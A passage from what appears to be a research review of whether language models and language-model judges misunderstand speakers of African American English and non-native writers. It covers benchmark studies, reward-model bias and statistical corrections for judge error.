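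Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports no detectable overall difference in accuracy between engineering questions in Persian and in English for four models, including GPT-5. Yet the answers to up to a fifth of the questions switched between right and wrong when the language changed. Each model answered only once, so some of these switches may be random. Still, comparing average accuracy would not reveal that a model misreads some questions in Persian and an equal number of different questions in English.

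### Confident replies and hidden errors

So far, the accuracy scores have come from answer keys. Open-ended replies usually have no key, so people judge whether they are correct, and style influences their judgment. Hosking and colleagues instructed five models to write assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google to check. They also checked a sample of the replies themselves. Leaving out refusals, the percentages of replies marked as containing a factual error were:

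| Style of reply | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction about style | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the replies where the researchers found the most. The cautious replies may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' figures are rough, since they checked only 300 replies, about 60 for each style, and were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But even if the true error rates were equal, the crowdworkers' figures would be misleading, because the crowdworkers marked errors in cautious replies three times as often as in assertive ones.

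Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality. This doesn't establish which causes which, because better replies may sound more confident. The study's models date from 2023, but Chen and colleagues' 2026 study found that longer replies received higher factuality ratings, which suggests that style may still influence readers.

Accuracy ratings do sometimes fall when a model has misunderstood the user. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some replies that the same model had written for a different prompt. These replies should be about as factual as any others, but the crowdworkers marked more of them as factually wrong. The obvious mismatch evidently made them distrust the facts. A subtler misunderstanding, such as advice on shortening the CV, would not prompt the same suspicion.

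Style can even reverse a comparison between groups if a model is more assertive with one of them. Models adjust their style to the user. Akpinar and colleagues found that Claude models used more complex language with users who claimed high authority. In the MIT study, Claude 3 Opus told one less educated user that it could not give "a confident answer" given his background. Suppose a model writes assertively to group A and cautiously to group B, with the error rates in the table. Group A gets false information in 24.6 per cent of replies and group B in 12.5 per cent. Crowdworkers would report 2.2 per cent for group A and 7.1 per cent for group B, and conclude that the model was less accurate for group B.

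## Do models miss what dialect speakers and non-native writers mean?

A speaker of African American English (AAE) might ask a model, "My brother work nine to five and don't take no breaks. How many hours he get paid for?" In AAE, two negatives can express a single negation, so the brother takes no breaks and the answer is eight. A model that misreads the question as saying he does take breaks might subtract an hour for lunch and answer seven. A model that understood the question could also answer seven if it got the subtraction wrong. A model that answers eight and then offers to correct the user's grammar has understood the question, even though the user may dislike the reply.

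Most dialect experiments record only whether the answer was right or how the reply sounded, but their details can sometimes narrow down what went wrong.

### Reasoning problems in AAE

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *One Language, Many Gaps*, hired speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 problems from seven existing tests of coding, mathematics, logic and planning. The rewrites had to sound natural but keep every number, condition and technical detail. Other AAE speakers checked the wording, and people who don't speak AAE checked that no essential information was lost. The resulting dataset, ReDial, pairs each AAE problem with its original in Standard American English (SAE), and both versions have the same correct answer.

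Across 13 models, average accuracy fell from 59.7 per cent in SAE to 52.9 per cent in AAE. The planning problems describe a set of steps, some of which can run at the same time, and ask how long the whole job takes. They produced the most striking results:

| Model | All problems, SAE (%) | All problems, AAE (%) | Planning, SAE (%) | Planning, AAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 78.3 | 31.2 |
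| GPT-4o, with an instruction to think step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 | 76.2 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 87.9 | 71.7 |
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 94.2 | 92.5 |

The 240 planning problems account for about four-fifths of the answers GPT-4o lost in AAE. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step more than doubled its score on these problems, even though that instruction contains no information about what the AAE means. GPT-4o could evidently work out what many of the problems meant, so its first answers may have failed for another reason. Perhaps the informal wording led it to answer quickly, while the SAE wording led it to show its working. But thinking in steps may also have helped it interpret the AAE, so this evidence isn't decisive. The instruction also doesn't always narrow the gap between SAE and AAE scores, which for the older GPT-4 was 6.7 points without it and 11.5 with it.

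Some of the errors are clear misreadings. When one AAE problem began "you gon' write a python function" and then gave the function's name, GPT-4o took this as a general statement rather than an instruction to use that name. Lin and colleagues give several such examples but no count, so the share of errors due to misreading is unknown. One of their examples of ambiguous AAE, "4 fewer boxes of apple pie than on Sunday", is ordinary standard English, so dialect can't explain the model's trouble with it.

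A model might also do worse because the text is unusual. To test this, Lin and colleagues added typos to the SAE problems, which made the text harder for models to predict. For the larger models, the typos lowered accuracy less than AAE did. Inserting AAE grammar automatically also lowered accuracy less than having people rewrite the problems, so part of the difficulty seems to come from phrasing that grammar rules don't cover. For example, "encode the answer" became "wrap it up", which is also less precise, so the rewriting itself may have made some problems harder.

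Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, had an LLM convert 2,850 exam questions and 1,333 logic problems into African American English (AAE). On average, the seven models they tested lost 11.0 points in the social sciences, 10.3 in the humanities, 7.3 in science and mathematics, and 3.8 on the logic problems. This pattern points towards misreading, because the logic problems should have suffered most if AAE mainly weakened the models' reasoning. It is only weak evidence, since the conversion may have changed the meaning of some questions. When the researchers converted the AAE back into Standard American English, they measured 93.7 per cent semantic equivalence.

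They also compared the models' explanations, using a readability score that rises as sentences and words get shorter. All seven models' explanations scored higher for AAE questions than for SAE questions. GPT-4's, for example, scored 48.5 for AAE and 40.5 for SAE. This is a difference in style, since a model can understand a question perfectly and still explain it in simple words. Some users may prefer the simpler explanations, and others may feel patronized.

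### How lucky answers exaggerate the drop

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used software to apply the grammar of six varieties of English to the questions in three multiple-choice tests. They left the answer options in Standard American English (SAE). They measured accuracy on all the reworded questions, and separately on only those that the model had answered correctly in SAE. They prefer the second measure because a question that a model can't answer in SAE reveals little about dialect.

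The two methods can give very different results. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the small model Gemma 2B scored 34.1 per cent in SAE and 34.2 per cent in AAE, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. But of the questions it had answered correctly in SAE, it answered only 84.4 per cent correctly in AAE, a drop of 15.6 points. The table shows roughly what happened per 1,000 questions:

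| | Right in AAE | Wrong in AAE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right in SAE** | 288 | 53 | 341 |
| **Wrong in SAE** | 54 | 605 | 659 |
| **Total** | 342 | 658 | 1,000 |

Counting only the questions that the model answered correctly in SAE includes the 53 correct answers it lost but leaves out the 54 it gained. Any change in wording can change a low-confidence answer, and a correct answer can only change to a wrong one.

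Lucky guesses make this bias larger. Suppose a model knows the answers to 12 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 88. It will guess about 22 correctly and score 34. If new wording makes it guess again, it will still answer the 12 correctly, but only about a quarter of the 22. It therefore repeats 17.5 of its 34 correct answers, or 51 per cent, which looks like a drop of 49 points. Yet its overall score is still 34, so the new wording did not make the model less accurate.

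The remedy is to repeat the test in SAE and see how many of the original successes survive:

drop due to AAE = share of SAE successes repeated in SAE − share repeated in AAE

If Gemma repeated 88 per cent of its successes in the second SAE run, AAE would account for 88 − 84.4 = 3.6 points, not 15.6. The second run needs SAE wording that has been changed about as much as the dialect changes it, because an identical run would produce identical answers when the scoring software always takes the model's most probable option. Pan and colleagues' main results lack this baseline.

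Comparing overall accuracy avoids the bias if both scores cover the same questions. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MMLU fell by 2.3 points in AAE overall, and by 7.7 points on the questions it had answered correctly in SAE. Its largest overall drop was 6.1 points, in Chicano English, but the software could reword only 6,772 questions into that dialect, while the SAE score covers 11,672. The reworded questions may have been harder to begin with. Results can also differ between varieties. In *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) translated questions into an African American and a West African variety, and reported a notable drop in accuracy for one of them.

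Even a real drop on these tests doesn't show that a model misread the question. Pan and colleagues attribute much of the decline to three grammatical features. One is "y'all" in place of "you", which hardly changes an exam question's meaning, so any harm probably comes from its unfamiliarity. Another is "it" in place of "there", as in "It's a bakery on the corner". A model might take "it" to refer to a particular thing, which would be a misreading, but accuracy falls in the same way in both cases.

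### When the dialect changes the label

Classification tests leave less room for reasoning failures, because the model only has to say what a message expresses. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) reported such a test with 17,479 real AAE tweets. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE and then back into AAE, and six open models labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the original tweet and its SAE version received different labels in 15 to 53 per cent of pairs.

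Some of these changes could be the translator's fault. To reduce this problem, the researchers introduced *conditional dialect group invariance* (cDGI):

cDGI = Pr(AAE label = SAE label | AAE label = back-translated AAE label)

This is the probability that the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet get the same label, given that the original and its back-translation do. If the translation changed the tweet's feeling, the back-translation would probably get a different label too, which would exclude the tweet from the measure. The measure also covers only tweets whose back-translations native speakers judged natural. A score of 1 means that changing the dialect never changes the label.

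| Model | Label changed between AAE and SAE (%) | Same, within the cDGI condition (%) | Label changed between the two AAE versions (%, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 15 | 13 | 3 |
| Phi-4 | 19 | 17 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 21 | 19 | 8 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 22 | 21 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 51 | 42 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 48 | 47 |

The last column comes from dividing the share of tweets labelled the same in all three versions by cDGI. For Llama, this gives 0.278 / 0.525 = 0.53, so the two AAE versions got different labels about 47 per cent of the time. The estimates are rough because cDGI covers only some of the tweets.

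For the first four models, rewriting the tweet in SAE changes the label far more often than rewriting it in AAE does, which is good evidence that dialect matters. Llama and DeepSeek change their labels almost as often between two AAE versions as they do when the tweet is switched to SAE, so most of their apparent sensitivity to dialect may be general instability.

The condition in cDGI doesn't remove that instability, because some labels match by chance. A model that picked one of three labels at random would give both AAE versions the same label a third of the time, and its cDGI would be 0.33 even though dialect had no effect on its labels. As with the multiple-choice tests, a second SAE wording would provide the missing baseline.

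A changed label suggests that the model interpreted the writer's feelings differently, which is closer to missing the writer's intent than a wrong exam answer is. But the measure can't show which label was right. A tweet also isn't a request, so someone who posts that "ain't nobody" helped her move may not want a model to do anything.

The researchers also measured how strongly each model expected a passage to continue in SAE. In all six models, this preference was strongest with syntactic features, especially negative concord ("ain't nobody"). It was also fairly strong with markers before the verb, as in "she done finished", and weaker with forms such as "we was" and the habitual "be" in "he be working". These results describe the models' style preferences and don't show which messages they misread.

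The preference and the changed labels may still be related. When the researchers shifted Phi-4's internal activations towards those AAE produces, it chose the AAE continuation of an AAE passage 58.3 per cent of the time, up from 39.3 per cent. Its cDGI also rose from 0.77 to 0.87.

### What speakers notice and how models reply

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal messages in ten varieties of English. Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies on nine five-point scales, including one for how well the model had understood the message. Two of the varieties were Standard American English and Standard British English. Speakers of the other eight, which included African American, Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English, rated GPT-3.5's comprehension 9 per cent worse on average than speakers of the two standard varieties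 did. They also rated its replies 15 per cent more condescending and 25 per cent more demeaning.

The comprehension ratings are the most direct evidence here that models understand some varieties less well, but they have several weaknesses. The raters hadn't written the messages, so they were judging whether the model had understood someone else. They may also have given condescending replies lower comprehension scores because they disliked the tone. Low expectations may have raised scores, as one Jamaican rater was "kind of impressed" that ChatGPT understood as much as it did. The kind of message also varied with the dialect, since the Indian and Nigerian texts were personal letters, the Singaporean ones were text messages, and the standard ones came from Reddit.

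Fleisig and colleagues also told the models to match the writer's style. GPT-3.5's comprehension ratings fell by 6 per cent, so a reply that imitates a dialect doesn't show that the model understood it. With the same instruction, GPT-4 scored 10 per cent higher than GPT-3.5 for comprehension, but raters also scored its replies 18 per cent higher for stereotyping.

Recognising a dialect's grammar and using it are also separate abilities. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested whether models could find five grammatical features, such as the habitual "be", in 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning did best, with an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.69 without reasoning and 0.65 for GPT-4.1 mini.

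The models then wrote the next turn of each conversation from a summary of what it should convey. An automatic classifier found at least one of the five features in 14 per cent of the real speakers' turns, but in only 7.5 per cent of those by GPT-4.1 mini and 5.0 per cent of those by Gemini with reasoning. Gemini with reasoning had the lowest rate even though it had been the best at recognising AAE. Because the summary meant the models didn't have to infer the speaker's intent, the difference is one of style.

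De Timmerman and colleagues had one linguist label the grammar and used no annotators who speak African American English (AAE). Even a perfect score on the first task would show only that a model can identify a construction when asked to look for it. The model might still misinterpret "don't take no breaks" in a payroll question.

### Non-native phrasing

Writers who learned English later in life can write sentences that look clear but don't say what they meant. One cause is *false friends*, words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning. A Spanish speaker might ask, "How can I assist the conference in Madrid?" because *asistir* means "to attend". A model could reply with sound advice on volunteering even though she wanted to buy a ticket.

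Literal translation can have the same effect. A Spanish or French speaker who writes "I have 20 years. Can I rent a car in Ireland?" may be giving her age, but a model might think she has been driving for 20 years. Communities also differ in how they make indirect requests. Someone who writes "My report is due tomorrow and my English is not good" may be asking the model to correct the report, in which case encouragement alone would be little help.

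These cases are useful for testing whether a model understood the user's intent because each reading leads to a different reply. Broader measures of fluency are less useful because they count misleading phrases and harmless mistakes together.

The most detailed evidence on non-native English also uses a broad measure. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou and colleagues varied the fluency of prompts by having an LLM translate Chinese originals into English at set levels of vocabulary, grammar and spelling. An LLM judge then scored the replies from 1 to 5. The judge also had an accurate translation of the original prompt, so it could compare each reply with what the user had meant to ask and not just with the clumsy English.

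A one-point improvement in a prompt's fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points, depending on the aspect of fluency. Using a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21. The two aspects with the largest effects were "mechanics", which includes spelling and punctuation, and "content". But the instructions for producing poor content called for vague ideas and few supporting details, so those prompts may have contained less information, which could worsen the reply to a native speaker too.

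The judge gave a single score for overall quality, so a low score could mean either that the model misunderstood the request or that it understood the request but answered poorly. The study's prompts also came from an LLM rather than from people learning English. Zhou and colleagues say they didn't try to reproduce every pattern of non-native writing, and that writers with other first languages make different mistakes. For example, false friends between Spanish and English would not appear in translations from Chinese.

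Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, converted standard English into eight second-language variants and added three levels of typos. Second-language English and typos together generally lowered performance more than either did alone, though the combined loss wasn't the sum of the separate losses. They measured overall performance and didn't identify which errors changed the meaning.

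It is unclear how far these findings apply to the leading models of 2026. Lin and colleagues finished their tests in December 2024, the July 2026 audit used open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and De Timmerman and colleagues used smaller commercial models released in 2025. Newer reasoning models may misread fewer people, but that needs testing. On ReDial, the reasoning model o1 lost only 2.6 points in AAE, while GPT-4o lost 11.6, and reasoning greatly improved Gemini's recognition of AAE grammar.

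### An experiment that would isolate missed intent

To find out whether a model misreads one group more than another, a tester could combine several methods that researchers already use:

1. Show speakers of each variety the same situations, such as a CV with a blank second page. Use pictures where possible, so that nobody copies the wording of the instructions.
2. Have each person record what she needs, then write the request as she normally would.
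3. Send each request to the model in three separate conversations. In the first, the model simply answers. In the second, it restates the request before answering. In the third, the tester adds a plain statement of the recorded need.
4. Repeat the first conversation to see how much the answers vary by chance.
5. Ask the writers whether each restatement matches their record, and check whether each answer solves the problem.

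The table gives hypothetical percentages for three models, with SAE writers first and AAE writers second:

| Problem for AAE writers | Correct restatements | Successful answers | Successful answers with the need supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed intent | 94 and 80 | 85 and 73 | 90 and 88 |
| Weaker reasoning | 94 and 93 | 85 and 73 | 90 and 79 |
| Style only | 94 and 94 | 85 and 85 | 90 and 90 |

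The first two models have the same 12-point gap in successful answers. Supplying the need reduces the first model's gap to 2 points, which suggests that misreading caused most of it:

share due to missed intent = (12 − 2) / 12 = 83%

The second model's gap is still 11 points, but its restatements are almost equally good for both groups, so the gap arises after the model has interpreted the request. The third model serves both groups equally well, and any complaint about it would be about its tone.

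Stating the need in SAE also changes the style of the prompt, so the model might answer better because the message looks more formal rather than because the need is clearer. To check for this, the tester should also try a clear statement of the need written by an AAE speaker. If only the SAE statement helps, the model is responding to the style.

None of the studies described here ran this experiment. In ReDial, AAE speakers reworded existing problems instead of expressing their own needs. Seshadri and colleagues gave real AAE and SAE speakers the same customer-service tasks, but they found a gap in success, which doesn't show how the model interpreted the messages.

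The closest attempt may be one by Lin and colleagues, who, according to Pan and colleagues, had models translate AAE problems into SAE within the prompt and still found significant gaps. This is a kind of restatement, but a model that misread a problem would have carried the mistake into its translation. ReDial already contains the original SAE problems, so researchers could add the correct one after each AAE version. Any gap that remained could not be due to the model having only the AAE wording to go on.

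## How do language-model judges distort the comparison?

Testers with thousands of replies to grade often use a language model as the judge instead of asking every requester. The judge usually sees the request, one or two replies and some grading instructions, but no record of what the requester meant.

### How a judge can share the model's mistake

The judge has to interpret the same words as the answering model, so it can make the same mistake. How much this matters depends on whether the two misread the same requests.

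Suppose a model misreads 25 of 100 requests from AAE speakers, so it understands 75 per cent. One judge misreads a random 25 of these requests, and a second judge misreads the same 25 as the model. Each request has only one possible misreading, and each judge passes any reply that fits its own reading.

| | Random mistakes | Same mistakes as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to misread requests that the judge passes | about 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
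| Replies to understood requests that the judge passes | about 56 of 75 | 75 of 75 |
| Understanding reported | 62.5% | 100% |

Both judges interpret requests equally well, but the one that shares the model's mistakes can't detect any of them.

There is little direct evidence that judges and answering models misread the same dialect requests. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that all six models preferred SAE even after a passage written in AAE, but a shared preference about style doesn't establish that models misread the same sentences. The preference also depended on the test, since Gemma 3 chose the AAE version 63.4 per cent of the time when it had to pick between two continuations of an AAE passage.

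A newer judge may still have trouble with AAE. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested models on a modified version of ReDial, the set of paired reasoning problems in AAE and SAE. Models from all four families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the AAE versions. In nine smaller models, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while typos and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2.

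Judges can also approve an answer to the wrong question when no dialect is involved. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested four judges on LLMBar, which has 419 instructions, each with a better and a worse reply. In 134 of these, the worse reply answers a similar but different instruction. The judges scored 80.6 per cent on those items, counting a tie as half a point, and 92.7 per cent on 100 ordinary ones. These judges also had the help of a better reply to compare with the wrong one, which a judge that sees only advice on shortening the CV does not have.

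### When the user's wording changes the verdict

A researcher can test whether a judge reacts to the user's wording by rewording the request and keeping the reply the same. Yang did this with ten *reward models*, which are trained to predict which replies people prefer. Developers use their scores to train other models, so a bias in the scores can spread to those models. Each reward model scored the correct answer to a ReDial problem twice, once after the SAE version of the problem and once after the AAE version.

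Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores on average, but they didn't consistently favour one dialect. Across all ten, correct answers to coding problems scored higher when the question was in SAE, while answers to logic and planning problems scored slightly higher when it was in AAE. The differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and further training could reverse them. One developer's reward model favoured SAE by 0.41 points when built on a base version of Llama 8B, and AAE by 0.19 when built on the instruction-tuned version.

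Yang scored only correct answers, so the results suggest that a judge won't mark down many good replies just because the user wrote in AAE. They can't show whether a judge passes more bad replies when the user writes in AAE, which is the error that would hide a model's misreadings.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts from an existing test, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and used software to convert the prompts and replies into AAE. All 17 reward models picked the preferred reply less often in the AAE versions, by 4 points on average and up to 7, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but favoured the reply that supplied a PIN in the AAE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

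Because this test changed the prompt and the replies together, it can't show which change caused the drop. A few prompts, however, contained nothing for the software to convert, so only the replies differed and the user's wording can't explain a change in the model's preference. One of these prompts asked for help with blood test results. A reward model scored the reply that recommended seeing a doctor higher when the replies were in SAE, but scored the one that cheerfully offered to interpret the results higher when they were in AAE.

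### When the reply's wording changes the verdict

Mire and colleagues also compared the reward models' scores for SAE and AAE versions of the same reply. All 17 scored the SAE version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, and still did so by 0.34 to 0.85 when the prompt was in AAE. A judge like this would give a model lower scores for answering AAE speakers in their own dialect.

On 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets, six of the reward models significantly favoured SAE and nine significantly favoured AAE. These texts had no prompts, so they don't represent conversations well. But AAE speakers had rated one of the software's two sets of conversion rules at only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the penalty on the converted text may be for awkward writing rather than dialect.

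Yang's results seem to conflict with a general penalty for AAE, but the two studies changed different texts. Yang kept the reply the same, whereas Mire and colleagues found their largest differences when the reply was in AAE. Yang also scored single words as replies to a question about the greatest thing ever, and words found only in AAE texts scored higher than words found only in SAE texts. But the SAE words included "Calculate" and "regardless", which are strange answers to that question, so this result is weak evidence about full replies.

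*Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues) found no significant penalty for African American English (AAE). GPT-4o graded 394 pupils' answers containing an AAE feature, such as a double negative, on a scale from 0 to 4. It also graded copies in which a researcher had replaced that feature with standard English. The originals averaged 1.36 and the copies 1.39. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o is fair to AAE speakers, because most copies still contained other nonstandard features or misspellings.

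At least one copy also changed the pupil's meaning. The pupil wrote "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars", which in AAE would normally mean that nobody can pay more than $12. The copy says the opposite, "any one can pay more than 12$ dollars", so a human can misread AAE just as a language-model judge can.

Studies of whole languages disagree about whether judges favour English. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions in 15 languages. In one test, one answer was in English and the other was in a different language. A judge that does better when the English answer is correct is partly choosing by language. Most judges favoured English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still nearly always favoured the English answer, but M-Prometheus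 usually favoured the non-English answer.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the language of the answer matters more than the language of the question. Their evidence is stronger when the two answers are in different languages. When the answers are in the same language, the printed formulas for the two effects appear to be swapped.

Yin gave four judges good answers in English, each paired with its Chinese translation, and allowed ties. The judges declared a tie between 82 and 98 per cent of the time, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. The two findings may be compatible, because a judge that can't identify the right exam answer may choose by language, whereas a judge comparing a text with its translation can detect that they match. The studies also used different judges, and Yin tested only one language besides English.

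When Yin had GPT-4.1 mini translate each LLMBar instruction and both replies into Chinese, or into a mixture of Chinese and English, 10.7 to 14.4 per cent of the judges' preferences changed. Some of that is general instability, since translation into Chinese changed 14.2 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's preferences, and swapping the order of the two English replies changed almost as many, 13.6 per cent.

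The changes also made the judges less accurate. For GPT-4.1 mini, 14.1 per cent of verdicts on the Chinese versions changed between right and wrong, and accuracy fell from 77.9 to 71.7 per cent. About 10 verdicts in 100 therefore changed from right to wrong, and about 4 from wrong to right. All four judges were significantly less accurate in Chinese, though translation errors may account for part of the drop.

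When comparing groups of users, this loss of accuracy matters more than a preference for English. Someone who writes in Chinese will usually get Chinese replies, so the judge rarely has to choose between replies in different languages. But a judge that is worse at assessing Chinese will misjudge more of that user's conversations.

### When the presentation changes the verdict

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 tweets in African American English and a Standard American English version of each. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, either by itself or next to its pair. They generally rated the Standard American English tweets higher on positive traits in both settings, but the differences were mostly larger when the tweets appeared side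 by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by 52 per cent. Other Llama models did not consistently show this increase.

Rating a tweet's apparent intelligence is a different task from judging whether a reply addressed a request. Side-by-side judging also normally compares two replies to one user, so a judge sees two dialects together only if the replies differ in dialect. Still, the study suggests that testers should avoid showing a judge an AAE speaker's conversation next to an SAE speaker's. Naming the dialects may not help, because it increased the side-by-side differences for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model.

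The effect of presentation can differ between groups. In *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a small Qwen model compared good replies with deliberately damaged versions, in both orders. Swapping the order left its verdict unchanged for 63 per cent of English pairs but only 48 per cent of Swahili ones. It preferred a reply padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones. These figures are rough because there were only ten original replies per language.

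Small changes to the grading instructions also affect scores. When Siedahmed and colleagues told GPT-4o not to mark pupils down for AAE, the original answers gained 0.34 points and the standardised copies gained 0.26. The new instructions also dropped the requirement that an answer include a complete explanation to earn full marks. That could have raised both scores by itself, so the gains may not come from removing a bias.

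### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, she can estimate the true rate of understanding. *Sensitivity* is the share of understood requests that the judge marks as understood. *Specificity* is the share of missed requests that it marks as missed. The judge reports success when it correctly passes an understood request or wrongly passes a missed one:

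observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a model understands 90 per cent of group A's requests and 75 per cent of group B's. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both groups, but its specificity is 0.70 for group A and 0.40 for group B, perhaps because it shares more of the model's misreadings of group B.

Group A: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885

Group B: 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.8625

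The judge reports 88.5 and 86.25 per cent, so a gap of 15 points appears as 2.25. Rearranging the equation gives the same correction as for requesters who accept bad restatements, now written in terms of sensitivity and specificity:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Group A: (0.885 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.585 / 0.65 = 0.90

Group B: (0.8625 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.2625 / 0.35 = 0.75

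The correction needs separate error rates for each group. If the tester had measured the judge's specificity only in group A and used 0.70 for both, she would have estimated group B's rate as 0.5625 / 0.65, or 86.5 per cent, and the gap as 3.5 points. The correction also fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge is then equally likely to pass understood and missed requests.

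In practice, the tester has to estimate the error rates from a limited number of replies, and this makes the corrected figure much less certain. If *t* is the true rate, the variance of its estimate is approximately

[variance of observed rate + *t*² × variance of sensitivity + (1 − *t*)² × variance of specificity] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The denominator is 0.65² for group A and 0.35² for group B, so the same sampling error does over three times as much damage in group B. Suppose the judge scores 2,000 requests from each group. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 15-point gap then depends on how many replies the tester used to estimate the error rates:

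| Replies used per group | Interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 understood and 100 missed | 1 to 29 |
| 400 understood and 400 missed | 7 to 23 |
| Error rates known exactly | 10 to 20 |

Without the correction, the interval runs from roughly 0 to 4 points, which is narrower but nowhere near the true gap.

Finding enough missed requests takes many verdicts, because the model misses only 10 per cent of group A's requests and 25 per cent of group B's. Finding 100 from each group would take verdicts from about 1,000 requesters in group A and 400 in group B. Those verdicts would measure the gap to within 5 points without any judge. Using a judge saves effort only if the tester can apply the same error rates to many later replies. That is risky when the answering model changes, because a judge that detects one model's misreadings may misread requests the same way as another model.

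One option that takes less work is to create misses on purpose. KC's method damages a good reply by cutting sentences or changing numbers, so nobody has to label which version is worse. To test for misunderstanding, a tester could instead give the judge a polished reply to a different reading of the request, such as advice on shortening a CV when the requester hasn't started writing one. These misses, like planted restatements, would have to be as hard to spot as real ones.

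### Which remedies help?

Giving the judge the requester's recorded intent addresses the shared misreading directly. The judge can compare the reply with "remove the empty page after my one-page CV" instead of guessing what she meant. If this raised specificity to 0.90 in both groups of the example and left sensitivity at 0.95, the judge's uncorrected rates would be 86.5 and 73.75 per cent, a gap of 12.75 points compared with the true gap of 15.

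A judge can still make mistakes when it has a record of the user's intent. Yerukola and colleagues gave GPT-4 the speaker's true meaning when it judged replies to irony and metaphor, but it still disagreed with individual annotators on nearly a quarter of the replies. The judge may also misread the record if the requester wrote it in African American English. Translating the record into Standard American English could help, but the translator might change its meaning, so the requester should approve the translation.

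Rewriting all the replies in one style addresses only the judge's reaction to their wording. It could stop a judge from penalising replies in AAE or rewarding more formal ones, but a judge that misread the request would still think advice on shortening the CV was right. The rewriter can also accidentally repair a bad reply or damage a good one. Yin addressed this by telling the translator to preserve every error. The rewriter should also not see the request, so that it can't adjust the reply to fit.

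Another approach is to train the judge to treat dialects equally. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give AAE tweets the scores it had given their SAE versions. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the average score difference between dialects fell for half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the results were mixed, and the paper's summary and detailed results differ on which traits improved. Even a fully consistent judge could approve the same misreading in both dialects.

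Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, propose combining several judges. Whether this helps depends on how often each judge is wrong. Suppose three judges with the error rates in the example vote on every reply, and their mistakes are independent. For group A, voting raises specificity from 0.70 to 0.78. For group B, it lowers specificity from 0.40 to 0.35, because each judge passes most misses and the majority passes even more. Sensitivity rises to 0.99 for both groups. Majority voting passes 91.5 per cent of replies for group A and 90.7 per cent for group B, so the gap almost disappears.

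A tester should validate the judge separately in each group against verdicts from people who know what the requests meant, and must include both good replies and misses. Fu and Liu tested five judges on equivalent material in 25 languages and found that agreement between languages averaged only about 0.3 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Agreement was particularly poor for languages with little training data, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

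That average makes the judges look somewhat worse than they are, because kappa can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 approved 97.7 per cent of the answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. The study also can't show how often the judges approve bad answers, because every answer in it was a correct reference answer. A judge that approved everything would have scored 100 per cent.

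## Whose judgment counts when raters and requesters differ?

To measure how often a judge makes mistakes, a tester needs verdicts to treat as correct. The requester is the obvious person to give them, but she is usually unavailable by the time anyone studies her request, so testers rely on outside raters. Most evidence on how well these raters do comes from research on search engines, sarcasm and emotion. This evidence applies to language models only by analogy, because choosing the better list of web pages or naming a feeling is a different task from working out what a request was for.

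### People who judged their own searches

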